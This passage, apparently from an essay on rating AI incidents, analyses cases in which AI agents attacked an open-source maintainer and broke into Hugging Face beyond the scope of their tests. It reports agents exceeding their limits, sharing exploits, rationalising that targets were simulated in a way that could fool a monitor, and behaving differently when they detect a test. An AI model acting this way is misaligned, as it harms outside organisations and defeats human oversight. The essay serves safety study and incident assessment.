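A frequency also lets us estimate an ongoing danger from the rating of a single event. Only one run in 122 seems to have produced the sustained attack on the open-source project. If each such attack has an expected loss of £100,000, the average is about £820 a run, or £8.2 million over 10,000 runs. This estimate is only as reliable as the £100,000 figure, but even a modest near miss can matter if testers repeat the conditions often enough.

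The 8% describes those conditions and no others. It depends first on the mix of models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

At the same rates, AISI would have had about 26 such runs if it had used only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol.

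In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A simple calculation gives a range of about 4% to 15% for the true rate, but it assumes that the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is wider.

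Anthropic's review of its own tests, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, found six runs among 141,006 in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times as high, but the ratio doesn't measure the relative danger of the tests, because Anthropic counted actual break-ins while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed ones. Anthropic had also meant to run its tests without internet access.

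Later tests have the same limitation. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI built simulated challenges and selected the ten scenarios that most often led to out-of-scope behaviour. Selecting scenarios this way finds problems efficiently, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Safeguards without known failure rates

INES assumes that a safety layer fails about once in 100 times, and the NRC has decades of records on diesel generators. AI safeguards have no comparable record, but some early measurements exist. AISI's researchers simulated the attack on the open-source project and varied the information available to the agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 continued to attack in every sample even after the researchers added 16 pieces of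 information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That is a failure rate of 12% for one safeguard, a written prohibition. With only 25 samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. The prohibition was in a summary of the agent's earlier work, and it might have had more effect in the agent's main instructions. The rate also varies by model. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

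OpenAI reports that, in its own preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in a commercial coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI was not using this safeguard when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Barriers that fail together

Even accurate failure rates would not be enough, because the methods multiply them as if barriers failed independently. Suppose that two barriers each stop nine agents in ten. If their failures are independent, one agent in 100 gets past both. But if every agent that gets past one barrier is capable enough to get past the other, one in ten gets past both, which is ten times as many even though each barrier's failure rate is unchanged.

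One form of this problem has already appeared. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by reasoning, without good grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an automated monitor might accept this reasoning, and that for this reason one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident. The model's judgement and the monitor are therefore not independent barriers, because a single bad argument can defeat both.

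Another problem is that AI agents can run in many copies. A nuclear plant has a few diesel generators, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. The problem was worse at Hugging Face because the agents shared what they found. After one agent discovered a weakness and another confirmed it, hundreds switched to exploiting it. A barrier count for one agent is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a group that can communicate.

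INES adds only one level for a common cause, which is too small a correction here. A more cautious rule would count several safeguards as one layer unless someone has shown that no single agent or shared discovery can defeat them all. OpenAI draws a similar lesson for its own security, which it says needs multiple overlapping and independent controls for each objective.

### Neither an accident nor sabotage

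INES excludes malicious acts, and these events are hard to classify as malicious or not. The agents deliberately chose their targets and worked to get in, but they were trying to complete a task, not to hurt anyone, and nobody at OpenAI or AISI wanted them to break in. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way its owner never intended.

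The evidence about what the agents understood is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. AISI can't be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Most of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often continued the simulated attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

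Intent may not matter for rating, because a capable agent can pick out weak safeguards and defeat several together, as a saboteur can, whether or not anyone calls it malicious. These events most need a rating, so an AI scale would have to include them and drop the assumption that failures are random. The European aviation scheme does have a category for deliberate interference, but it uses the same barrier weights there as for any other occurrence.

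### Criteria for an international response

Like the decision trees for software flaws, the 2026 proposal from Gomez and colleagues leads to a decision instead of a score. Its eight criteria lead to one of three results: *escalate* if the incident needs international coordination, *alert* if governments should share information or offer support, or *discard* if no international response is needed.

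An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then lead to escalation even if nobody was harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other events, the assessor groups incidents with the same cause, grades the harm, and checks whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. A final criterion covers near misses that revealed a weakness other systems or countries may share.

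Propagation matters because present harm can be a poor guide to later harm. Suppose malicious software has infected ten computers and the number doubles every day. After 20 days it will have infected about 10 million. A £1 million theft that can't spread would be far less urgent, even though it would look far worse on the first day.

To judge whether harm is irreversible, assessors ask in turn whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of private data.

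Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the rating of the Hugging Face intrusion depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If it includes temporary loss, the case would be escalated, because OpenAI's agents acted outside its control for days. If it covers only cases where the developer can't regain control, the harm is too slight for escalation, and the near-miss criterion would probably make the intrusion an alert. The AISI case would probably be an alert too. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten earlier incidents and classed one as an alert in which a coding agent publicly attacked a maintainer for rejecting its code.

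The proposal leaves out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first days and do not need it. The World Health Organization's rules, which the proposal partly follows, likewise require countries to report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent avoids the difficulty that INES would have with both events. But the criteria still require judgement about what was "closely averted", and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of the ten incidents differently.

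### The charge of speculation

A sceptic can fairly say that potential ratings for AI would be guesses presented as measurements. The AISI figure above ranged from £150 to £10 million though the known facts had not changed. The people who know most about an incident may also have reasons to exaggerate it, since a frightening incident makes a product look powerful. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. Willison (2026), a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters.

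Willison's point affects how we interpret the behaviour, not how dangerous the event was. A leak at a plant that has disconnected its alarms is unsurprising, but an inspector would still want to know what stopped it. The suspicion of a stunt is less plausible in the AISI case, where a government body reported its own failure and a student outside it had spotted the malware.

The sceptic is right that figures for expected loss are too uncertain to publish, but that is not a reason to rate only harm. Rating only harm would give the AISI tests the lowest level, the same as a test in which every agent stayed within the rules. Yet investigators know that an agent submitted malicious code and that outsiders stopped it. They can report how far an event went and what stopped it without estimating what would have happened next.

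Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last. The sequence of ignored alerts and failed barriers is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is a forecast about future AI systems, which no rating of this event could establish.

Testers can reduce some of the guesswork by rerunning an incident in a simulation with one safeguard removed at a time and counting how often the attack gets through. AISI has begun to do this with the information given to the agent. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the attack.
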